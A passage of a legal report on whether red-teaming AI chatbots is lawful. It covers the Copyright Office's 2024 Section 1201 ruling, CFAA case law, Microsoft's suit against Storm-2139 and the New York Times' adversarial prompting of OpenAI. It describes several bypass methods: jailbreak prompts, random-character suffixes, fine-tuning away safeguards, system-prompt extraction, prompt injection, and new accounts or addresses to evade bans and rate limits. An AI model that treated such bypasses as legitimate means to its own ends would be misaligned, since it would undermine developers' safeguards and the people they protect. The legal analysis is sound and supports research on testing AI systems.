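She left out models that researchers run themselves and AI built into devices, because the supporters had no example of the ban obstructing research on either. Longpre and colleagues' own paper counted against them on downloadable models, because it had noted that researchers could test these without risking their accounts.

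The supporters' draft also allowed circumvention for work on someone else's computer system only if the owner or operator authorized it. The researchers complained that operators did not authorize them, so this condition would have excluded nearly everyone the exemption was for. Perlmutter analyzed unauthorized research instead.

### Which work does a user reach?

Section 1201 protects access to copyrighted works, so it matters what a person gets access to by prompting a chatbot. A hosted AI system usually contains several programs that display the interface, add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, filter text and enforce usage limits. Perlmutter thought copyright likely protects at least some of these programs.

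But it was unclear whether researchers gained access to any of these programs by getting past a safeguard. Nobody had conclusively determined whether copyright protects an AI model, and a user of a hosted system may never have access to the model, because other programs pass messages between them. DVD CCA and AACS LA argued that defeating a safeguard gives a user no more access to the underlying work than before. In the pharmacy example, a customer who talks the chatbot into changing a dose gets a harmful answer but sees no more of the software than one who asks about opening hours.

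Perlmutter called the evidence on this question "thin" and left it open, because she could decide the petition on other grounds.

### Probably lawful research

She was more definite about infringement, concluding that any copying in the research that would otherwise infringe copyright would probably be fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of protected works. The researchers read a platform's policies, tested whether they could get forbidden output, studied how the safeguards worked and published their findings, often with the harmful parts removed.

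She found that all four of the main fair use factors favored the researchers. They used the software for a new purpose, to produce information about its flaws. The works were functional code rather than art, and researchers needed to reproduce very little of it. A paper about a chatbot's failures does not replace the chatbot in the market, and the Hacking Policy Council argued that fixing the flaws would make the product more valuable.

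This finding was not enough to win the exemption. The supporters also had to prove that Section 1201 itself was hindering them, and they failed on two grounds.

### The first ground: the companies control the systems

Even if researchers had an exemption, a company that runs a model on its own computers could still close their accounts, limit their purchases, change the model in the middle of an experiment or stop showing data they relied on. It could do all of this without invoking copyright law.

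Perlmutter cited the researchers' own statements to support this point. The academics had told her that the risk of losing an account could "by itself" deter research. The Copyright Office cannot order a company to keep a customer, and the safe harbor paper acknowledged that legal protection does not prevent suspensions.

### The second ground: the research is probably not circumvention

Perlmutter then considered whether researchers were circumventing anything. The table gives her view of each barrier on the evidence she had.

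| Barrier | What researchers do | Does the barrier effectively control access to a work? | Is the conduct circumvention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account requirement | Log in with valid details, then break the terms of use | Yes | No |
| Suspension | Open a new account | Yes, through the login | No |
| Rate limit, a cap on requests in a given period | Slow down automatically, or connect from different network addresses | No | Probably not |
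| Safeguards against unwanted output | Write adversarial prompts, or train the model further | No | Probably not |

A login is the clearest case of an access control, and Perlmutter said that a researcher who hacked one could violate Section 1201. But most federal trial courts to consider the question had held that using a valid password is not circumvention, even if the user has no permission. One court wrote that circumvention requires more than giving someone else a username and password. A banned researcher who opens a new account still goes through the login in the usual way. The researcher may be breaking a contract, and Perlmutter added in a footnote that she was not endorsing the conduct.

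She did not consider rate limits to be access controls, because they require users to limit their requests rather than supply anything. Programs that wait longer after each error are complying with the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explained how to write them. She had less evidence about researchers who change network addresses, and relied on a trial court's ruling about a website that blocked traffic from certain internet providers. The court rejected the claim because visitors could still reach the site through other providers.

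Her analysis of safeguards matters most for red teaming. She divided them into filters outside the model, hidden instructions added to a prompt, and training that makes the model less likely to give harmful answers. None requires a user to provide a key or password before using the system. An almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through, and the boundary between allowed and forbidden ones is unclear. In one study she cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60 percent of phishing-related content even though nobody was trying to evade them.

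Perlmutter also distinguished jailbreak prompts from the "jailbreaking" of phones, which has its own exemption. A person who jailbreaks a phone gains access to its operating system to install or remove software. A person who uses a jailbreak prompt sends text, and Perlmutter saw no evidence that the system processes it differently from any other text. She thought that adding strings of seemingly random characters to a prompt came closest to traditional circumvention, but doubted that even these strings disabled a safeguard any more than clever wording does. Because further training can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, she also doubted that they were effective access controls against that method.

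Perlmutter's reading fits the statute's purpose better, because the statute concerns measures that control access to a work, and a chatbot's safeguards mostly control what it will write for people who already have access. A developer's lawyer could still point out that the legal definition of circumvention includes "avoid" and "bypass", and that people in the field routinely describe jailbreaks as bypassing safeguards.

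### Where another agency disagreed

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, supported an exemption. It agreed with Perlmutter that creating new accounts and getting around rate limits fall outside Section 1201, but disagreed about using jailbreaks to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide a model's behavior. Developers often train models not to reveal these instructions, and the NTIA considered extracting them with a jailbreak to be circumvention of an access control.

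This case is harder than the pharmacy customer's because the system prompt is an existing text, it may be long and original enough for copyright to protect it, and the safeguard is meant to keep users from reading it. Perlmutter answered only that jailbreak prompting, as the evidence described it, was unlikely to be circumvention. She did not address safeguards that block access to a text that may be copyrighted.

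The NTIA also thought an exemption could still be useful despite the terms of use, because breaching a contract may carry a lower penalty than violating Section 1201. It asked Perlmutter to at least read the existing security exemption as covering some AI research. She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption and partly because the exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's authorization.

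She also said she would have "significant reservations" about any exemption for using other people's servers without a legal right to do so. Running a large model costs money, and heavy unauthorized use might make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services.

### The missing evidence of harm

The supporters said fear of Section 1201 was discouraging research, but Perlmutter found no specific project that anyone had abandoned because of it. Gelei Deng and colleagues, who tested jailbreaks on several chatbots, left Baidu's Ernie out of their main experiments partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions, but they did not mention a fear of being sued. Reid Southen opened two more Midjourney accounts after his bans and finished his project, and Perlmutter saw no sign that the company had threatened him under Section 1201. Other teams attacked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's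 Bard without reporting any trouble.

Perlmutter accepted that supporters of the exemption did not always need to produce a threatening letter. But she doubted that a claim under Section 1201 would succeed, and without a concrete example she saw no objective basis for researchers' fear of one. Her standard is hard for researchers to meet, because someone who drops an idea after talking to a university lawyer usually publishes nothing about it.

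She also had reason to think an exemption could do harm. If the government exempted good-faith researchers who write jailbreak prompts, a court might infer that everyone else who writes them is breaking the law. That could leave reporters and ordinary users worse off.

### Why the refusal partly helped

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024), which took effect on October 28, 2024, confirms that the Librarian adopted Perlmutter's recommendation in full. HackerOne lost the exemption it supported, but Cohen wrote in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that the ruling "lessened legal risk" for independent researchers.

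The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law published a similar reading by Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra. Geiger had represented the Hacking Policy Council in the proceeding. The Council had asked the Copyright Office to confirm that common research methods do not violate Section 1201, and Geiger and Chopra welcomed the result as that confirmation. The methods they listed were jailbreak prompts, prompt injection, creating new accounts after a ban and getting around rate limits. If a company threatens a researcher under Section 1201, the researcher can now cite the government's analysis in reply.

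The list slightly overstates the certainty of the recommendation. Perlmutter repeatedly limited her conclusions to the evidence before her, and on safeguards she wrote that the conduct "does not seem to qualify" as circumvention. Her examples were jailbreak prompts that researchers themselves typed into chatbots. Prompt injection often means planting instructions in material that someone else's AI agent will read, which raises questions about other people's systems that she did not consider.

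Her reasoning covers more people than the exemption would have, because it depends on what a person does to an access control, whatever their motive. It helps a reporter or an opposing lawyer as much as a university researcher. It would also help someone with bad intentions, although other laws may apply to them.

### What remains at risk

An exemption would have been a regulation that researchers could rely on for three years. Perlmutter's explanation for refusing one is an expert opinion that judges may find persuasive but do not have to follow. The decisions she cited on passwords came from trial courts, whose rulings do not bind each other.

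The opinion also does not affect contracts, so OpenAI can still forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and close the account of anyone who does it. The opinion does not settle what counts as unauthorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal computer-crime law.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that Section 1201 likely still bans researchers from breaking encryption or digital rights management, the technology that restricts the use of digital files, for purposes other than security. For example, if a phone maker stored an encrypted AI model on its phones, a researcher who decrypted it to look for racial bias would be bypassing a conventional access control, and she could not be sure that the security exemption protected her.

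### The 2027 cycle

Perlmutter invited researchers to try again in the next proceeding if they could show that Section 1201 was affecting their work, and suggested that Congress might want to act. The Trump administration tried to remove her in May 2025. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to suspend a lower court's order that lets her stay in office, according to Mondaq's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-opens The Door On The Copyright Office’s AI Training Report* (2026). The litigation over her removal had not ended, but if she remains in office, she will also make the next recommendation.

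That proceeding, the tenth, opened on June 9, 2026, and petitions were due by August 24. On October 28 the Copyright Office announced that Perlmutter intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which had met meaningful opposition. There was no AI exemption to renew, but the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes good-faith security research, so that exemption should continue until October 2030.

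The U.S. Copyright Office grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions, together with the disputed one on medical devices, into ten classes. Its public summary, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), names only Class 8, on repair, so it does not show whether any class covers AI research. Supporters of each class have until December 7, 2026, to submit legal arguments and evidence. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22.

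If one of the classes covers AI research, its supporters will need evidence that was missing in 2024, such as a project that someone dropped on legal advice about Section 1201. A case involving an encrypted model on a device would avoid both of Perlmutter's main objections, because the researcher would control the device and would have to break a real access control. If no class covers AI research, researchers will have to wait for the following cycle or persuade Congress to act, because the deadline for new petitions has passed.

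## Microsoft's lawsuit over bypassed safeguards and the limits of US computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main law that determines whether getting past a chatbot's safeguards can amount to breaking into a computer, which the Copyright Office's opinion did not settle. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the CFAA, and companies can sue. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group of people, accusing them of using stolen credentials and bypassing the safeguards on its AI services. The allegation about stolen credentials gives Microsoft a much stronger case than a developer would have against a researcher with her own account.

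### The case against Storm-2139

Microsoft filed its complaint on December 19, 2024, in the Eastern District of Virginia, against ten people it could not yet name, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. Microsoft later called the group Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members built the tools, others sold access to Microsoft customers' accounts, and the buyers used that access to make forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft says they made thousands of harmful images.

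The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. In response, some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online.

On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against one of them, but kept the right to bring them again, and said it was preparing criminal referrals.

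There appears to be no public report of a final judgment or criminal charges since then. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases, mentions arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt over other operations, but only a court-ordered seizure of domains for this one. The allegations therefore remain unproven. The preliminary injunction means the judge thought Microsoft was likely to win, but the defendants may never have contested the evidence.

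Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims. The table's last column is an inference about a tester who uses her own account and has not been banned.

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Could it apply to the tester? |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | The defendants entered its computers without authorization | Probably not |
| Circumvention, under Section 1201 | They used stolen keys to get past access controls, and also got around content filters | Only the part about filters, which the Copyright Office's reasoning undermines |
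| Trafficking in circumvention tools, under Section 1201 | They supplied tools and services designed for this | Possibly, if she publishes a tool and a court accepts the argument about filters |
| False designation of origin, under trademark law | The images carried Microsoft's name in their metadata | Only if she distributes images in a way that suggests Microsoft approved them |
| Racketeering | They ran an organized scheme of fraud | No |
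| Trespass to chattels, under Virginia law | Their unauthorized use burdened Microsoft's computers | Unlikely, unless she overloads the service |
| Interference with contracts, under Virginia law | They used up money in other customers' accounts | No |

Microsoft's CFAA claim depends on how the defendants accessed its AI service. Microsoft argues that the service is not open to everyone on the internet, that customers must identify themselves to use it, and that the defendants got in with other people's identities. It is suing three of the unidentified defendants under the CFAA even though they do not appear to have made anything that broke its terms. If Microsoft's account is right, they violated the law by getting in, regardless of what images they requested.

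Microsoft could therefore win on its claim about the stolen keys, without the court deciding whether defeating a safeguard is illegal. Its argument about filters matters more to researchers, because it shows that a large company will argue in court that getting around a content filter is unlawful access to software. A ruling that accepted this argument would contradict the Copyright Office's view, but Microsoft probably does not need such a ruling to win.

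### What counts as authorization

The CFAA's best-known provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. It applies to practically every computer connected to the internet. A first violation can be a misdemeanor, but is a felony in some circumstances, such as when the offender acts for financial gain. A company can usually sue only if the violation cost it at least $5,000 within a year.

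Congress did not define authorization. If a website's terms of use could set the limits of authorization, breaking those terms could be a federal crime. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in June 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*.

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his own valid login to look up a license plate in a law enforcement database for money. Department policy allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction six to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as files, folders or databases. Van Buren was entitled to get license plate records from the database, so his improper motive did not make the search a crime under the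 CFAA.

Barrett compared the test to a gate that is either up or down. She worried that the government's reading would make it a crime for employees to read the news on a work computer or for people to use a false name on a social network. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, thought that permission ordinarily depends on purpose. A valet, for example, may drive a customer's car to park it but not take it for a joyride.

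In a footnote, the majority left open whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized, or whether a contract or policy can too. A developer could still argue that its terms put part of a system completely off limits. It would have more trouble arguing that the terms allow a user to send prompts for one purpose but make it a crime to send them for another.

*Sandvig v. Barr*, which a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., decided in March 2020, is closer to red teaming. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to test whether hiring websites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. They planned to create profiles of fictitious job seekers and post fictitious jobs, although the sites' terms prohibited false information. Fearing prosecution, they sued the government before starting and argued that the CFAA violated their right to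 free speech.

Judge John Bates held that breaking the terms of a consumer website is not in itself a crime under the CFAA. He objected that the opposite reading would let every website owner write criminal law. Since the researchers' plan was lawful, there was nothing left to dispute, and he did not decide the free speech question. Many AI researchers are in almost the same position, since they also hold accounts, break the terms and test for discrimination, but no other court has to follow the decision.

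### Public pages and revoked permission

*hiQ v. LinkedIn* concerned hiQ Labs, which copied information from public LinkedIn profiles and used it to sell employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. In 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter demanding that it stop, and blocked some of its access. hiQ asked a court to make LinkedIn let it continue.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sided with hiQ in 2019. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider after *Van Buren*, and in April 2022 it reached the same result. The court reasoned that anyone could view the profiles without a password, so collecting the information after LinkedIn's letter was probably not access "without authorization". It did not settle the question, because it was reviewing a preliminary injunction and had to decide only whether hiQ had raised serious questions.

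The Ninth Circuit had been much stricter in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which involved password-protected accounts. Power ran a website where people could manage several social networks at once, and it entered Facebook accounts with their owners' permission. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network address, but Power switched to other addresses. The court held that breaking the terms of use was not enough to violate the CFAA, but that Power violated it by continuing after Facebook's letter.

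The two rulings are consistent if the deciding factor is whether the system requires a login. A website owner can withdraw permission to use a system behind a login, but not to view public pages, because nobody needs permission for that. Most systems researchers test are behind a login. A chatbot that answers anyone without an account is closer to a public LinkedIn profile, although a court might consider it relevant that each answer uses the company's computing power.

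### The Justice Department's policy

On May 19, 2022, the Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors to decline CFAA charges against people doing good-faith security research. Under the department's definition, the person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money from the owner to keep quiet is not acting in good faith, even if they call it research.

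The policy still appeared to be in force in January 2026, when HackerOne's Ilona Cohen discussed it as current. The department can change it without Congress's approval. It gives researchers no rights they could enforce in court, and it does not bind state prosecutors or companies that want to sue.

Cohen doubted that the policy covers all AI research because it uses the words "security flaw". A tester who gets an AI agent to reveal another customer's data has found such a flaw, but one who shows that a hiring tool ranks women lower probably has not. Jailbreaks are harder to classify. Developers run bug bounties for them, which supports calling them vulnerabilities, but a jailbreak that produces an offensive joke exposes no data and gives nobody control of a computer.

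A second part of the policy narrows this gap because it applies whether or not the conduct is research. It says prosecutors should not bring charges when the only wrong is a breach of the terms, such as using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids it or creating fictional accounts on a hiring website. A researcher who tests a chatbot for racial bias through her own account can rely on this part even if bias is not a security flaw. It helps her much less once the company has told her to stop, because the department treats a clear written demand that she has received and understood as ending her authorization.

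### Three testers

Courts decided all of these CFAA cases before ChatGPT came out, so applying them to AI takes some inference. How much inference depends greatly on whether the person is the pharmacy's customer testing from home, a researcher the developer has banned, or someone using a stranger's account.

Suppose the customer logs in with her own account and, in breach of the terms, persuades the chatbot to change a dose. It is settled that the CFAA does not make permitted access a crime because of an improper purpose. It is also settled in the Ninth Circuit that breaching the terms does not by itself violate the Act, and *Sandvig* supports the same conclusion elsewhere. Treating a jailbreak as only a breach of terms is an inference, but a strong one, because the chatbot wrote the faulty plan in reply to a message she was allowed to send, and she did not open any file or database that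 was closed to her.

The answer could change if she deliberately got the chatbot to show her another patient's prescription. That record is in a part of the pharmacy's system that customers may not enter, which is close to what the majority in *Van Buren* described. The pharmacy could argue that she bypassed a restriction on access. She could reply that the pharmacy connected its chatbot to the records and that the chatbot gave her access. No ruling discussed here settles that argument, and a careful tester would use dummy records or a second account of her own. Extracting a system prompt falls between the two examples, since the chatbot uses that hidden text in every conversation.

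The second tester keeps going after a ban, which is legally risky in the Ninth Circuit under *Power Ventures* if the developer sent a clear demand to stop and the system requires a login. It is less clear whether an automatic suspension notice has the same effect as a lawyer's letter, especially if the notice gives no reason. The tester could also argue that a company that gives an account to anyone with an email address has authorized her new account too. That argument is weaker if she used a false name to avoid being recognized, because the company did not know whom it was letting in.

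The Copyright Office's view is that opening a new account after a ban is not circumvention. That view gives little protection under the CFAA, because under *Power Ventures* the main issue is whether the company had withdrawn its permission. A banned researcher who wants to continue would do better to appeal, work with someone who still has permission, or test a model she can run herself.

The law is clearest for the third tester, who uses stolen credentials. Using them is access without authorization, whatever prompts the tester sends, and the CFAA has no exception for good motives. The Justice Department's policy might not help either, because testing through a stranger's paid account spends the stranger's money and so is hard to describe as designed to avoid harm.

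The law is more complicated when someone uses borrowed credentials. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), former employees of a recruiting firm got into its database with the login of a current employee who had agreed to share it. The Ninth Circuit upheld David Nosal's conviction because the firm had revoked his access and the current employee had no authority to restore it. But in *Power Ventures* the same court accepted that account holders' permission might have been enough until Facebook objected. A doctoral student who uses her supervisor's account with his consent is probably not committing a crime if the developer has never told her to stop. She may well be breaking the developer's terms, though, and her supervisor may be too.

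None of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues collected in 2024 was a prosecution or lawsuit that began with good-faith red teaming of an AI model. Microsoft's lawsuit is not such a case either, because Microsoft does not allege that any defendant was testing something in order to report a flaw.

### Contract claims after the CFAA

Microsoft makes seven claims, none of them for breach of contract, although it accuses some defendants of violating its terms. Someone who gets in with a stolen key may never have accepted a contract with Microsoft. Breach of contract is the most obvious claim against a researcher who opens her own account, because she accepted a contract to do so.

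hiQ's later history shows how much this can matter. In November 2022, about six months after hiQ's second victory in the Ninth Circuit, the trial court ruled that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles and by having contractors use fake accounts. Some of hiQ's defenses remained for trial, but the parties settled in December. hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban on copying LinkedIn's data. It also accepted liability under the CFAA over the use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. A settlement sets no precedent, but the company that won the leading decision in favor of collecting public data still had to stop collecting it.

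hiQ was a business that sold what it collected. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit that published criticism, so its dispute with X, formerly Twitter, is a better guide for researchers. X sued it in 2023. According to Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor*, X complained that CCDH had collected posts with an automated tool, against the terms of service, and then used them in reports meant to drive away advertisers. X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to prove that CCDH had published something false.

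X's suit also included a CFAA claim over data it supplied to Brandwatch, a social media analytics company. X alleged that another organization had shared its Brandwatch login with CCDH, which would make CCDH similar to the student using her supervisor's account. The trial judge, Charles Breyer, rejected the claim because X had counted the cost of its own investigation as its loss, while he read the Act as requiring harm to computers or data. Microsoft also relies partly on the cost of investigating, but it adds the value of the services that the defendants took.

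In March 2024, Breyer (2024) dismissed the whole suit in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*. The contract claim failed mainly because X sought tens of millions of dollars for advertisers who had left after reading the reports, and Breyer held that it could not use a contract about data collection to recover losses caused by speech. He concluded that X was trying to punish its critics. He also applied California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants end weak lawsuits over public speech early.

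X appealed, arguing that Breyer had wrongly turned a "garden-variety contract- and tort-law case" into one about free speech, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. X is right that researchers accept the same terms as everyone else and that a good cause does not cancel a contract. hiQ lost on a similar promise not to copy data. But a court enforcing that promise would normally order CCDH to stop or make it pay for the burden its data collection put on X's computers. The advertisers left because of what the reports contained, and they might have left even if CCDH had copied every post by hand.

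The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Knight Institute asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the dismissal of X's lawsuit (EFF, *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2024). The court heard the appeal on September 30, 2026, and the judges appeared skeptical of X, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* (2026). One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. The Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* lists the case as awaiting a decision.

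If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Breyer, red teamers in California and the other western states will have a strong defense against a developer's largest claims. A developer could still close their accounts, ask a court to order them to stop, or claim the cost of the computing they used, which would usually be small. A lawsuit could also leave them with legal fees. CCDH won in the trial court within eight months but was still defending the case more than two years later, which is easier for an organization with outside support than for a doctoral student. If the court reverses, a developer could try to recover sales it lost because of an accurate report about its chatbot, without proving that anything in the report was false.

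## The New York Times, OpenAI and adversarial prompts as evidence in court

The New York Times ran its own tests on OpenAI's products and submitted the results in court as evidence that OpenAI had copied its journalism. OpenAI responded that the newspaper had hacked its products. Both sides have since paid experts to attack the same models. Judges in several countries have also had to decide what a chatbot's answer proves when the person who prompted it was preparing a lawsuit.

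### The 100 examples in Exhibit J

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, in the federal trial court in Manhattan. It accused them of copying its articles to train AI models that could reproduce parts of those articles for users. Exhibit J to the complaint contained 100 examples of output from GPT-4. Each output appeared next to the published article and matched long passages of it word for word.

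Lawyers in the case call this regurgitation. A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. If an article appeared often enough in its training data, the most likely continuation of the opening sentence may be the article's real second sentence. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) recounts that the Times used this by prompting the system with the first few words or sentences of its articles.

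In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss part of the suit. "The Times paid someone to hack OpenAI's products," it wrote, according to Axios' *OpenAI says NYT "hacked" ChatGPT to produce allegedly infringing results*. OpenAI said the Times needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug, supplied text from the articles it wanted ChatGPT to reproduce, and used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use. It added, "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way."

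Although OpenAI used the word "hack", it accused the Times of breaking its terms, not of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or any other anti-hacking law. Sending unwelcome prompts through an ordinary account is probably not unauthorized access. The Times called the hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false". Its lead lawyer, Ian Crosby, told Axios that the Times had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

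Both sides say that the prompts contained text from the articles, but they disagree about how hard the results were to get and whether anyone but a litigant would try. Typing the first sentence of an article is not obviously deceptive, and a reader who can see only the opening of a paywalled story has both the text and a reason to try it. OpenAI still maintains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times manipulated prompts to "manufacture forced regurgitation".

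Whether the Times broke its contract matters less in court than OpenAI implied in its filing. American judges in civil cases generally admit relevant evidence even if a party broke a contract to obtain it. OpenAI's stronger argument concerns how much weight the evidence deserves. The method's success rate would be 0.5 percent if 100 examples took 20,000 attempts, but 10 percent if they took 1,000. Exhibit J contains only the successes, so nobody can calculate the rate from it.

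### What Judge Stein made of the exhibit

On April 4, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled on the motions to dismiss in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). His opinion also covered similar suits by the *Daily News* and seven other newspapers, and by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether they make a plausible case.

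Exhibit J mattered most for the claim of contributory infringement. The publishers argued that if ChatGPT's users infringed copyright by generating copies of articles, OpenAI and Microsoft were liable for helping them. This claim required someone other than the two companies to have infringed, and the Times's testers were a poor example because a copyright owner generally cannot infringe its own copyright.

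The defendants relied on *Matthew Bender v. West Publishing*, a 1998 appeals court decision about compilations of court opinions. West, a legal publisher, argued unsuccessfully that a competitor's CD-ROMs let users recreate its printed volumes. To do that, a user had to retrieve and print every case in order, and West could identify no one who had done so except its own lawyer.

Stein distinguished that case on two grounds. The court in *Matthew Bender* had decided on a full record of evidence, whereas he had to decide only whether the claim was plausible. The Times had also supplied more than 100 pages of examples and alleged "widely publicized" infringement by actual users. He held that the examples and allegations together made it plausible that users were infringing. He let the claim proceed without discussing the hacking accusation in that part of his analysis, so he neither accepted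 nor rejected OpenAI's account of the prompts.

The Center for Investigative Reporting had attached only five examples, but the number was not decisive. Stein observed in a footnote that at least two of the five showed how easily a user could infringe. A simple prompt that works may therefore help a plaintiff more than a long list of difficult ones.

The same exhibit failed to support another of the Times's claims. US law forbids removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or a copyright notice, in order to enable or conceal infringement. The Times argued that because the outputs in Exhibit J lacked this information, OpenAI must have stripped it from the articles before training. Stein reasoned that the outputs were only excerpts, so the information could have been in the training data without appearing in them. He dismissed the claim but allowed the Times to try again.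 The result is partly due to how the Times tested, because a model given a prompt that starts with an article's first sentence generates the text that follows, and the byline comes before that sentence.

### Why the claim about users disappeared

In 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* made contributory infringement much harder to prove. OpenAI argued that the Times could not show the intent the decision requires. The Times then gave up its contributory infringement claim against OpenAI, according to *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows copyright suits against AI companies.

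On August 6, Stein dismissed the claims based on material contribution to users' infringement, and the Times and the *Daily News* group cannot bring them again. He also refused to let the publishers add new theories against Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause for changing their complaints so late. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes his conclusions, which rest on the publishers' withdrawal and on procedure, not on how anyone had obtained the outputs.

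To keep that claim alive, the publishers no longer need to show that ordinary users did what the Times's testers did. But the outputs still matter to the publishers' claim that OpenAI itself infringed, and to OpenAI's fair use defense. A chatbot that regularly reproduces articles could harm the market for the originals, which would count against fair use.

### From 100 examples to 250 million prompts

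On September 4, 2026, all sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on issues where the important facts are not in dispute. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) relies on evidence from searches of real conversations and from experiments with prompts. The table gives OpenAI's account of the main results, which the court has not adopted.

| Who did the work | What they examined | Result, according to OpenAI |
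|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation |
| Experts for the publishers | Real conversations, in several separate analyses | Rates between 0.000002 and 0.00011 percent |
| OpenAI's expert | More than 68,000 outputs from prompts about 710 randomly chosen works | None |
| OpenAI's expert | More than 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 works | On average, 2.3 percent of the content of the works |
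| Experts for the Times, the *Daily News* group and Ziff Davis, the owner of CNET | More than 250 million prompts, including on non-public models and with settings unavailable in ChatGPT | Parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of their works; on average, under 4.4 percent of each of those |

OpenAI described the Times's prompts as hacking. Two and a half years later, its own expert used prompting that the company calls "adversarial". A company can attack its own model without contradicting itself, but the choice shows that OpenAI, too, considers such prompts informative when it wants to demonstrate how little they extract.

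A search of real conversations shows how often users received copied text, while an adversarial test shows how much text a determined person can get out, whether or not anyone has tried. The conversations are better evidence of harm to the market, but they may show a court very little about whether a model has retained an article, because most people never ask for one.

Small percentages can still amount to large numbers. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 verbatim copies, and OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models each week. The Times alone is suing over about 6 million articles, so 2.6 percent would be about 157,000. But the extracts may be short. The longest verbatim passages that OpenAI cites from the conversations had 29 and 43 words, too few to substitute for a newspaper subscription.

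OpenAI's best precedent is *Authors Guild v. Google*, a 2015 decision by the federal appeals court that covers New York. Google had scanned millions of books and showed searchers short snippets. The plaintiffs' researchers tried hard to piece a book together but recovered no more than 16 percent of it, in scattered fragments. The court found fair use and treated the researchers' limited success as evidence that Google's protections worked, so a litigant's own test can help the other side. But Google had decided in advance which parts of a book nobody could see. A language model has no such fixed limit, and a better attack might extract more.

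At least a few people do seem to want what the Times's testers wanted. The publishers list third-party tools built on OpenAI's platform with names such as Bypass Paywall and Remove Paywall, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. At least one of these tools works from a web address that the user supplies, so it is evidence of demand for paywalled articles rather than of what a model retained from training.

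### The dispute over the conversations

Only OpenAI holds its users' conversations, so the publishers depended on it for evidence of ordinary use. OpenAI resisted on privacy grounds, proposing to search the sample of 20 million conversations itself and hand over those it found relevant. On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld an order to produce the whole sample in anonymized form, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports.

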